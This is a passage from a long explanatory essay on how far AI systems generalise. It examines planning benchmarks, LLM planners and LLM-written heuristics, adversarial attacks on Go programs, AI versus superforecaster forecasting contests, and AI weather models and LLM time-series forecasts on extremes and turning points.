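So the policy learned something general about planning, but it kept only about two fifths of its success in a new domain. Its success also varied widely between domains. It solved 68% of the problems about visiting every square of a grid, 23% of the block puzzles and 4% of the problems about delivering parcels. In the parcel domain, loading a truck and loading an aeroplane have the same role in the diagram, although often only one of them helps. The policy did no better there after training on parcel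 problems, so this failure has more to do with how the problems were described than with how far they were from the training domains.

The description also mattered a lot elsewhere. An earlier version of the network had the same facts about each domain, but its diagram didn't directly link actions that produce something to actions that need it, and it solved 0.6%. Adding those links and marking which actions and objects are relevant to the goal raised the figure to 22.6%. A learner may miss an important similarity between two domains if the description makes it hard to detect.

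A baseline that chose moves at random solved 99.7% of the small problems from the grid domain, so a perfect score there would have been almost no evidence that a policy had learned anything useful.

A more direct use of past cases did badly. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) describes a system that judges how hard a problem is by retrieving similar problems from other domains. The system was scored on how well it ranked problems by the length of their shortest plan, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. It averaged 0.40 in three unfamiliar domains, while counting the unmet goals scored 0.80 and a classical heuristic scored 0.93. The classical heuristic uses no past cases, only a simplified version of the problem's own rules in which actions never undo anything. The comparison covers only problems with plans of up to 12 steps,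 but on those problems a crude model of the new problem was a better guide to difficulty than its resemblance to old ones.

### Language models as planners

It is hard to tell how much a test differs from a language model's training data, which include a large share of the internet and certainly some block puzzles. Researchers therefore write new problems and disguise them by replacing every meaningful name with a meaningless one, so "stack" might become a string of random letters. The disguise doesn't affect classical planners, because they don't use the meaning of names.

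Older models often failed this test. GPT-4.1 solved 92% of ordinary block puzzles but only 18% of renamed ones, according to *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026). Qwen 2.5-72B's success rate fell from 67.5% to 40% as Debnath and colleagues renamed more of the words in the same 40 puzzles. Renaming the words did not make the puzzles any harder, so these models must have relied partly on familiar words.

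Newer models, which reason at length before answering, do much better. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 45 new problems in each of eight domains, including block puzzles with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. The latest version of the study, from 2026, gives these results.

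| Planner | Standard problems solved (of 360) | Disguised problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best classical planner on standard problems and nearly equalled it on disguised ones. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the disguised domains, for example by identifying a puzzle about pushing things around a grid as Sokoban. But recognition can't explain much of its success, because with the disguise it solved seven fewer problems overall in those four domains and also seven fewer in the four it didn't recognise.

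On block puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro often reasoned by putting every block on the table and building up from there. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that the model listed which blocks had to come off which others, and that its reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the plan. A model recalling finished plans would not need to do this. Gemini seems to be applying a general procedure, which it may well have learned from examples.

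Even so, the models haven't replaced classical planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of the 45 rover problems, while LAMA solved 34, and Gemini used far more computing power overall. If Gemini fails to find a plan, that doesn't show that none exists. Names also still affect strong models. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), an automated search for misleading names, a much harder test than random names, sharply reduced the success of several reasoning models, most of all on block puzzles.

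### Programs that language models write

A language model can also write a program once and let the program do the planning. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had each model write ten Python programs as candidate policies for each of ten domains, and for each domain kept the one that did best on ten small problems. If that program picks a forbidden action, other code substitutes a random allowed one. The system returns a plan only when it has reached the goal. Together, these two safeguards make every returned plan valid, however bad the program is.

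The policies solved 563 of 900 test problems, about the same as LAMA's 557. They solved all 90 problems in each of six domains and none in Sokoban or Floortile, a puzzle about robots painting floor tiles. When Chen and colleagues used the small problems to decide where to add search, the total rose to 630. The check excludes plans that don't work, but a policy may still wander forever without reaching the goal, and some transport plans were up to 100 times as long as LAMA's.

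Programs written by language models can produce good plans when they are selected for plan quality. *GenePlan* (2026) had models from the GPT-4o family repeatedly rewrite general planning programs and kept the better ones. The programs scored 0.91 for plan quality, where 1 is the best possible, compared with 0.93 for a classical planner that had 30 minutes per problem. Removing meaningful names made it much harder for the models to write working programs.

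Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, went further and sought heuristics that work in any domain. Language models rewrote a heuristic over 320 rounds, and the researchers kept versions that helped a search solve more training problems or solve them faster. The best resulting heuristic solved more problems in unseen domains than the strongest expert-designed one. Experts had spent years on some of their heuristics, while each run cost about $16 to $33 in model fees. Runs that began with an almost useless heuristic produced better heuristics than runs that began with one of the experts' best, apparently because they explored more varied ideas.

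These heuristics carried over to new domains far better than GADAR's policy did, but the two aren't directly comparable. A heuristic takes the new domain's rules as input, and a search then chooses the actions and corrects many of the heuristic's errors. A policy without search has to avoid fatal mistakes at every step.

### Losing at Go

Go programs search too, but a game of Go is too long for them to search to the end, so they stop after some moves and use a neural network to estimate who is winning. For years, the best of these programs have beaten every human champion.

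In 2022 researchers trained a program solely to beat one of these champions. It won most of its games against the champion, although amateurs could beat it. Its most successful trick was to let the champion build a ring of stones around a small group, and then surround the ring. The champion treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. An amateur player learned the trick and used it to beat leading programs without a computer's help during the games.

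The champion had played millions of training games against itself, and such rings must have been rare or harmless in them. Its record against ordinary opponents was real, but it was an average over the positions those opponents produce. An opponent who can choose the position can look for one where the heuristic fails. Go, like chess, is not opaque, and a person can see that the ring is in danger by counting the free points around it.

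Giving the champion more time to search reduced its losses but did not end them. Researchers then tried to remove the weakness by training programs on positions with rings, running repeated rounds of attack and defence, and building a program around a different type of network. These defences worked quite well against the attacks they were built for. But in tests published in 2024, newly trained attackers, some using new versions of the ring, still beat every defended program.

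## Evidence from forecasting everyday events

Elections and oil prices are opaque in a way that Go is not. A forecaster can't see what politicians and traders are planning, and she has no fixed rules for working out what could happen next, so she has to guess. But nobody arranges these events to trip her up, as the attackers arranged positions to trip up the Go programs. Researchers have been scoring forecasts of such events for decades.

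### Scoring a probability

Most of the recent studies use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The forecaster gives each event a probability *p*. The outcome *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Her score is the average squared error over *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Suppose she gives a 90% chance to a government surviving the year, 60% to a cut in interest rates and 20% to a rail strike. The government survives, rates don't change, and there is no strike. Her squared errors are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.2² = 0.04, and her score is their average, 0.41/3, or about 0.137. Lower scores are better. Somebody who knew all the answers would score 0, and somebody who always said 50% would score 0.25.

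A forecaster minimizes her expected squared error by reporting the probability she believes. If she thinks an event has a 70% chance and says so, her expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 100% instead, it is 0.3.

Besides calibration, the Brier score rewards telling more likely events from less likely ones, which a forecaster must do to beat the base rate. Suppose 30% of the events on a long list happen. Someone who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Someone who can divide the list into one half where 10% happen and another where 50% happen, and forecasts those percentages, is equally well calibrated but gets a better score of 0.17.

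### Experts and superforecasters

From the mid-1980s to the early 2000s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Many of his questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that the average expert did little or no better than someone who gave every answer the same probability. Simple formulas that extended recent trends beat the experts. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than outside it, which fits Kahneman and Klein's view that politics has too few regular cues for people to develop reliable intuition.

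Despite these results, a later tournament suggested that politics is at least partly predictable. Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency had teams of forecasters compete on hundreds of questions about world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Each year they picked out the most accurate 2%, whom they called superforecasters. Most of these people stayed near the top the following year, when they should have fallen back to the average if they had only been lucky. According to the Hindustan Times, Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

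A good record turned out to be a better sign of forecasting skill than the label "expert." *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, with polls of forecasters who worked in teams, using data from a large, multi-year forecasting competition. The two did about equally well. Small elite crowds beat larger, less skilled ones, so the choice of people mattered more than the choice between betting and polling.

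### A base rate, an adjustment and many updates

Superforecasters mostly work without a grand theory of politics, and they revise their forecasts as news arrives. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes the usual winning strategy as starting with a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly for whatever is unusual about the present.

Suppose a question asks whether a prime minister will leave office within a year.

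1. The forecaster finds that 20 of 100 prime ministers in similar positions did, so she starts at 20%.
2. A coalition partner then quits. She estimates that this is three times as likely to happen to a prime minister who is about to fall as to one who will survive. The odds go from 20:80 to 60:80, which is a probability of about 43%.
3. Six months pass without further trouble. If the danger is spread evenly over the year, she should now say about 24%.

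This heuristic leaves out most of what anyone could find out about the prime minister, and "similar positions" may not pick out the right past cases, since the reference-class problem arises here too. The factor of three is probably a guess as well. But the heuristic is disciplined, because each step is explicit and she can see which guess to change when her forecast is wrong.

The strategy works largely because most things don't change much in a few months. The forecasting site Metaculus instructs its own AI forecasters to "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" and to describe one way the answer could be yes and one way it could be no.

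Forecasters who update often can overreact, so part of the skill is keeping most updates small. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives an example from 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and investors shifted sharply towards expecting the US Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it had a strong incentive to pick a flattering example.

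### Simple formulas and growing data

Researchers have also tested formulas like those that beat Tetlock's experts against each other. In 1979 the forecasting researchers Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared methods on 111 series of figures, such as monthly sales, and found that simple methods did at least as well as complex ones. Some statisticians objected that the two had used the complex methods badly, so Makridakis organised a competition in which experts applied the methods themselves.

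That competition, published in 1982, used 1,001 series. Sophisticated methods again failed to beat simple ones reliably. One simple method was exponential smoothing, which moves each forecast part of the way towards the latest figure. If a shop expected 100 sales and made 120, a 30% weight on the latest figure makes the next forecast 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 100 = 106. Averaging several methods also worked well. In 2000, a competition with 3,003 series produced much the same results.

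The results changed as the competitions grew. The 2018 edition had 100,000 series, and the winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network that learned from many series at once. It was about 10% more accurate than an average of simple methods, but all six entries that used only machine learning did worse than that average. In 2020 the task was to forecast Walmart sales across 42,840 related series. This time the winner used only machine learning and beat the best simple benchmark by more than 20%, but more than nine in ten teams failed to beat that benchmark.

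A flexible rule fitted to a single short series mostly picks up noise, as in the example of the hospital with 20 past patients. A program trained on thousands of related series can learn how holidays and price cuts affect sales, then apply that to a product with little history. This works only if the series share lasting patterns. In a later competition on the returns of shares and funds, only about a quarter of the teams beat a forecast that gave every asset the same chance of every rank.

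A small gain in accuracy over a simple method can still be a large part of what is predictable. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets had only 3% less error than simple statistical models for sports results, and 6% less for film takings. In sport, though, the 3% gain was half as large as the gain from adding the teams' records to a forecast based only on which team was playing at home.

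### AI systems catch up

Statistical methods need a series of figures, but superforecasters can also use a news report or a politician's speech. Language models can read these too, and several groups now test how well they forecast. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes ForecastBench, a benchmark that releases 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from public statistics, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual over the next month. The other half are market questions from prediction platforms, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan will cause at least 100 military casualties, including at least one death, by a certain date.

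In October 2025 the superforecasters led with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best language model scored 0.101. Bastani and his co-authors extrapolated that models would catch up in about November 2026. They seem to have caught up sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference between several AI systems and the superforecasters.

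The top system, from the company Cassi, had a p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

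The results also differed by question type. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters, though on a provisional leaderboard.

The top systems do much more than ask a chatbot a question. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents search the news separately and each produce a forecast. A supervising agent looks for points of disagreement and runs further searches to resolve them. Finally, a formula moves the forecast away from 50%, because language models tend to give forecasts too close to 50% and may give 60% when the evidence supports 85%. Averaging the agents' forecasts also helps, since a single agent can miss a key fact or start from the wrong base rate.

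Much of the skill seems to come from searching for news. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave four older Claude models only the text of questions about events after their training. The models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a little better than the roughly 0.216 they would have scored by answering every question with the overall share of events that happened. Without news about each case, they could only slightly distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

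In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. One question was whether a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship would infect at least five people who had not been passengers. The Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system.

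The Cup is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the scoring gives the most points to whoever is closest to the truth for longest. A program that reads the news day and night can therefore gain points by updating sooner, even if its judgement is no better. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with one of the AI forecasting companies, compares such results to exhibition matches.

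### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment objects that ForecastBench compares today's AI with human forecasts from 2024. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered its questions once, in July of that year. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that they had many questions and little time, and did not work in teams. They also could not update their forecasts much, so they were missing the third step of their method.

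The AI systems also answered different questions from the superforecasters. For market questions, the institute adjusts for this by subtracting the error of the market's own price on the day the forecasts were due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of the benchmark's data, gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.083 and the market 0.1003 on the 57 settled market questions from the 2024 round, a lead of 0.0173 for the superforecasters. It gives Cassi's system a lead of 0.022 over the market on later questions. The comparison assumes that the market was about as hard to beat in both periods. It understates the AI system's relative performance if prices have become more accurate since 2024 and overstates it if they have become less accurate.

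The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the old baseline. Good Judgment expects the new round to have the same flaws unless the forecasters can work as they normally do.

Metaculus runs a separate series of contests that avoids the problem of the old baseline. A team of ten professional forecasters answers the same questions as the AI systems at about the same time, and Metaculus compares the team's combined forecasts with those of the ten best AI systems. A score of 0 means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the humans did better. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system in the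 summer, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, so selecting the best forecasters helps with AI systems as well as with people.

The other main objection is that some AI systems may copy market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants in its main contest the market price for each market question from ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with these prices, and that 26 of 122 matched them exactly. Cassi's system makes its own forecast first. If the forecast differs a lot from the market price, a language model reviews it. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that this step noticeably improved the system's score.

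Copying alone can't explain the best results, though. On a scale where always saying 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100, Dominus calculates that an entrant who just copied the price would score about 70.9, or 72.3 if they could look up the newer price on the due date. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. The superforecasters saw the prices as well, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

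Of the 527 entrants Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price and would have done better to copy it. None beat it convincingly once he allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's lead over the market looks significant when tested alone, which Dominus thinks is fair because the institute had singled Cassi out beforehand. But the institute chose Cassi for its position on the same leaderboard, so luck may account for part of the lead.

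Copying a market is a sensible heuristic for someone who only wants a good probability, but it works only when there is a market to copy. Nobody runs a betting market on dataset questions such as whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their yearly average, so the entries that outscored the superforecasters on those questions had to get their forecasts some other way. Bridgewater's system offers further evidence of independent skill. It did slightly worse than market prices on a harder set of questions, but combining its forecasts with the prices gave better results than the prices alone. Its forecasts must therefore have contained information that the prices did not fully reflect.

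Good Judgment replies that dataset questions suit machines because they come with plenty of data and clear base rates, and that developers have had time to prepare for them. It also notes that four Google DeepMind models led the superforecasters on the provisional leaderboard in March 2026, but that three had fallen behind by April. The institute now says its early rankings are fairly stable.

The point about base rates is true, but it is an odd criticism of a forecaster, since finding the base rate is the first step of the superforecasters' own method. *Telling the Future* argues that people often rely on judgement because the analysis would take too long, while an AI system can look up past frequencies for almost every part of a question. The dataset results are good evidence that this works when events of the same kind recur and somebody has counted them, but much weaker evidence about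 one-off events. The contests against Metaculus's professionals are more informative about one-off events, because Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems and the questions covered subjects from elections to company listings.

### A good average and a single forecast

Machines' calibrated guesses now roughly match the best human judgement on questions that settle within a few months. Long-range questions, causal questions and questions about AI progress are harder. But even the best humans fall short of knowing the answers. The superforecasters' score of 0.081 was about two thirds of the way from 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, to 0, the score for knowing every answer. Part of that improvement was easy, because many questions are nearly settled when forecasters see them. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points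 of 0% or 100%.

Forecasters with the same average score can also make different kinds of mistake. Suppose two forecasters each answer 100 questions. One gives 80% to the right answer every time, so her squared error is always 0.2² = 0.04. The other is completely certain every time, and is right 96 times and wrong four times, so his average is 4/100, which is also 0.04. Someone who hires him because of his Brier score will eventually act on a forecast that he was certain of and got wrong.

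Calibration doesn't remove this problem. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten unrelated events a 90% chance each, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them won't happen, and she can't say which. An investor who makes hundreds of small bets can accept that, because the wins cover the losses. A captain who asks whether it is safe to take a crew through a strait in wartime has only one voyage to decide about. Even if the forecaster says 95%, and ships get through on 95% of such occasions, the captain still doesn't know whether this ship will.

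## Evidence from forecasting extremes, turning points and interventions

A forecaster can give the captain a figure of 95% only because other ships have made the passage under similar conditions. If the enemy lays a new kind of mine, the figure may no longer apply. A good average score doesn't show that the forecaster can predict unprecedented events, because they are rare and barely affect the average. Researchers can study such events by withholding part of the historical record from a forecasting system and then testing the system on that part.

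### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Physics-based weather models use physical laws to calculate how the air will move, while AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could learn from weak cyclones how strong ones behave. They trained an AI model called FourCastNet on the world's weather from 1979 to 2015, but left out every moment when the air pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they trained another version that kept all the strong storms but left out a random quarter of the data.

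Sun and colleagues tested both versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The version trained on strong storms forecast them fairly well, though it somewhat underestimated their strength. The other version failed. In 2023 Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day, but every forecast from this version showed the storm weakening at first. Its forecast pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals, whereas a Category 5 storm is below about 970. When they started the forecasts after a storm was already stronger than any in the training data, the model forecast that it would weaken.

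The two versions forecast ordinary weather and storm paths about equally well, so someone who checked only their average accuracy would not have noticed that one was useless for the most dangerous storms.

The training data still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures just as low. But a different process drives those storms, and their winds depend less closely on pressure. They resembled tropical storms in the wrong respect, much as the tunnel story resembled the tumour puzzle in the wrong respect for the students.

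Sun and colleagues also trained versions on data that left out strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These versions did forecast that strong storms in that basin would intensify, though usually less well than the version trained on all the data. They did about equally well on three of the 13 western Pacific storms.

A follow-up study found the same thing with rain. In 2024 Dubai had about twice as much rain as the heaviest in the region's training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that two AI models still forecast it up to eight days ahead. Sun's team attributes this to the models' global training data, which included similar weather in other regions.

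These results fit the first step of the argument against heuristics, that a heuristic works in a new case only if the case shares whatever made the heuristic work before. They also show that a match can come from a distant place, though a storm stronger than any on Earth since 1979 has no match in another ocean. The cyclone experiment used a single model, and Sun and colleagues only speculate that other models would fail in the same way.

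### Judging forecasts of broken records

In April 2026 a team led by Zhongwei Zhang published a much broader test, which Messori and colleagues describe. The team looked at places on land where the weather in 2018 and 2020 broke the local record from the training period. In 2020 alone, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each point on the map and each time separately. Three AI models mostly beat a leading physics-based model on the weather as a whole, but the physics-based model did better on the records at nearly every forecast range. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin.

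Critics say this test favoured the physics-based model. Suppose a town's record is 40°C, and tomorrow there is a 20% chance of 44°C and an 80% chance of 36°C. A model trained to minimise squared error will forecast the average, 0.2 × 44 + 0.8 × 36 = 37.6°C. This forecast has the lowest expected squared error, but it will be 6.4 degrees too low whenever the record is broken. Somebody who always forecast 44°C would be exactly right on those days and eight degrees too high on the other four days out of five. Judging forecasts only on days when an extreme occurred therefore rewards people who always predict extremes, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

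In a later paper, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the physics-based model tended to score better when they counted only the extremes that happened, while AI models generally did better when they also counted false alarms. The AI models mostly erred by missing records, and the physics-based model mostly erred by raising false alarms. The better model for a town therefore depends on whether it would rather risk being surprised by a heatwave or preparing for one that never comes.

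A fairer test lets each system give probabilities. The usual score for this is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

Here *y* is the outcome, F(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most *z*, and 1[*y* ≤ *z*] equals 1 if *y* ≤ *z* and 0 otherwise. For any one value of *z*, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be at most *z*?" The CRPS adds up these scores over every possible *z*, and a lower total is better. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the size of the error.

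Suppose a forecaster gives the true chances for the town, 20% for 44°C and 80% for 36°C. Between those temperatures F is 0.8, and outside them it matches the outcome, so only this 8°C range adds to the score. If the temperature reaches 44°C, the score is 0.8² × 8 = 5.12. If it reaches only 36°C, the score is 0.2² × 8 = 0.32. The average score is 0.2 × 5.12 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 1.28, compared with 2.56 for always saying 37.6°C and 6.4 for always saying 44°C.

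Researchers can judge forecasts of records by counting only the values of *z* above the old record, 40°C, while still including every day. The honest forecaster then averages 0.64 and the one who always says 44°C averages 3.2, so exaggerating no longer improves the score.

### AI models that forecast a range of outcomes

Newer AI models produce ensembles, which are sets of possible forecasts. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, using the records-only CRPS for weather over land in 2022. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better for heat records and 34–41% better for cold records. Their lead shrank at longer ranges, and the results for wind were mixed.

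Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, counted the heat records that were hotter than every forecast in an ensemble. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, the physics-based ensemble missed 39–45% of records in this way, compared with 9–17% for Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. The physics-based forecasts were too similar to one another, and a standard statistical correction using past data reduced the misses to 9–16%. The AI ensembles still had better overall scores for heat records than the corrected version.

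So AI weather models can forecast beyond local records, at least for temperature. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues broke down WeatherNext 2's advantage over the physics-based ensemble on heat records two days ahead, about 99% of it came from occasions when no record fell. When a record did fall, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 3% worse than the ensemble's by ordinary CRPS. For the most extreme heat records they were 18% worse, but there were only 28 such cases, and neighbouring ones may have belonged to the same heatwave.

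The results also depend on the data used to check the forecasts. Nobody measures the temperature everywhere, so researchers compare forecasts with one of several reconstructions of the weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the older, single-forecast models and found that switching reconstructions could change which of them forecast temperature records best. Part of a model's apparent skill may therefore be agreement with the reconstruction it learned from.

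The same problem may affect cyclone forecasts. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare, the best AI ensemble put more probability near the storm's actual position than the physics-based ensemble did. But at short and medium ranges it underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The AI models' main training data also underestimate cyclone winds, and the models' storms resemble the storms in those data, so the error may have come partly from the training data.

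The AI models did reproduce the strengthening of wind as pressure falls. Chalumeau and colleagues ranked the storms' winds and pressures separately, to remove the effect of winds that were too weak overall. The correlation between the ranks was −0.83 for the best AI ensemble and −0.88 in the reference data. A model can evidently learn how two quantities are related and still get their size wrong. An emergency planner could trust such a model more for deciding which towns to warn than for predicting whether roofs will withstand the wind.

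Forecasts of a cold front over the US High Plains in December 2022 show a similar split. The temperature fell by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Messori and colleagues recount that, three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and position better than the physics-based models in routine use, which moved it too slowly. Researchers have suggested that the AI models had learned how fast fronts usually travel. But the AI models smoothed out the sudden drop in temperature that made this front unusual.

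Leaving out detail may even explain much of the AI models' success in ordinary weather. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI models learn how small, fast motions affect the large-scale weather without learning the rapid error growth that those motions cause in physics-based models. In their tests, a version of one AI model that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. A version that moves forward one hour at a time did so for only two days, although it worked in finer detail.

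Combining AI and physics-based models often works better than using either alone. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, a regional physics-based model gave useful warnings of 400 millimetres of rain three days ahead. When researchers fed it large-scale forecasts from an AI model instead of a physics-based one, the lead time rose to 8.5 days. The AI model was better at predicting where the weather systems would go, and the regional model could calculate how much rain they would bring.

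### When fast growth breaks

A record-breaking storm is an extreme version of a familiar kind of event. A turning point is harder to forecast in another way, because the recent trend points in the wrong direction. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable language models can make worse forecasts than less capable ones for series with turning points.

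Merrill and colleagues tested up to 30 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked their capability by their results on many other benchmarks. For each forecast, a model estimated the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the outcome. The researchers used these estimates to calculate a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), then calculated the rank correlation between capability and accuracy. This correlation is +1 if the more capable of any two models always forecasts better, and −1 if it always forecasts worse.

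The clearest test used simulated epidemics. The simulation divides a population into people who can catch the disease, have it or have recovered. New infections each day are proportional to the number of infected people multiplied by the share of the population who can still catch the disease, so cases grow roughly exponentially at first. Between day 70 and day 149, a public-health measure cuts transmission by 30–70%, and cases eventually fall. The models received 60 days of unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead.

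Extrapolating exponential growth that far produces enormous errors. If an epidemic has 100 new cases a day and the number doubles every week, it will have about 107 billion a day after 210 days. The more capable models were better at detecting the growth and extended it further, so their highest values were far above the outcome when cases fell.

A control experiment used numbers that rose in a straight line before a sudden drop. The more capable models did better on these, even when the drop was permanent, so a sudden drop alone was not enough to cause the problem. Extending exponential growth too far produces an error that keeps multiplying, unlike the limited error from extending a straight line.

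Merrill and colleagues then used real data, again as unlabelled numbers.

| Data | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth, then a drop | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, from 2006 | −0.67 |
| 12 episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Influenza, recent seasons | +0.14 |
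| Influenza, 1919–1951 | +0.22 |

The COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data were chosen because the growth was known to have ended, so those results don't show how often models fail this way in practice. The measles data are better evidence. They include all 1,339 usable seasonal series from US states and territories between 1928 and 1962, before the vaccine. For each series, the models were given 12 weeks of cases, starting in late summer. The more capable models were clearly better at forecasting two weeks ahead, with a correlation of +0.64. By eight weeks they had lost this advantage, and by 16 weeks they were worse than the less capable models.

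The influenza correlations are too weak to distinguish from chance, and only seven models were tested on the older data. The null result fits Merrill and colleagues' prediction that the effect requires fast growth, since influenza cases grow more slowly than measles cases. It also shows that the problem is not with disease data in general.

In a separate experiment with simulated epidemics, they compared a smaller and a larger version of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. At 210 days, the extra training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. This never happened with straight-line growth. Larger size and the extra training both made the forecasts worse, so differences between companies' models do not fully explain the pattern.

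### What the worse scores mean

The same measles forecasts gave a different result when Merrill and colleagues used them to answer yes/no questions, such as whether cases would pass a certain number, and graded the answers by Brier score. The more capable models did better at every threshold tested.

To see how both results can be true, suppose a state will have 1,000 measles cases. Two forecasters each give that number a 90% chance, but one gives the remaining 10% to 2,000 cases and the other gives it to a million. Both therefore give a 10% chance of more than 1,500 cases, and get the same Brier score on that question, 0.01. But the first forecaster's CRPS is 0.1² × 1,000 = 10, while the second's is 0.1² × 999,000 = 9,990.

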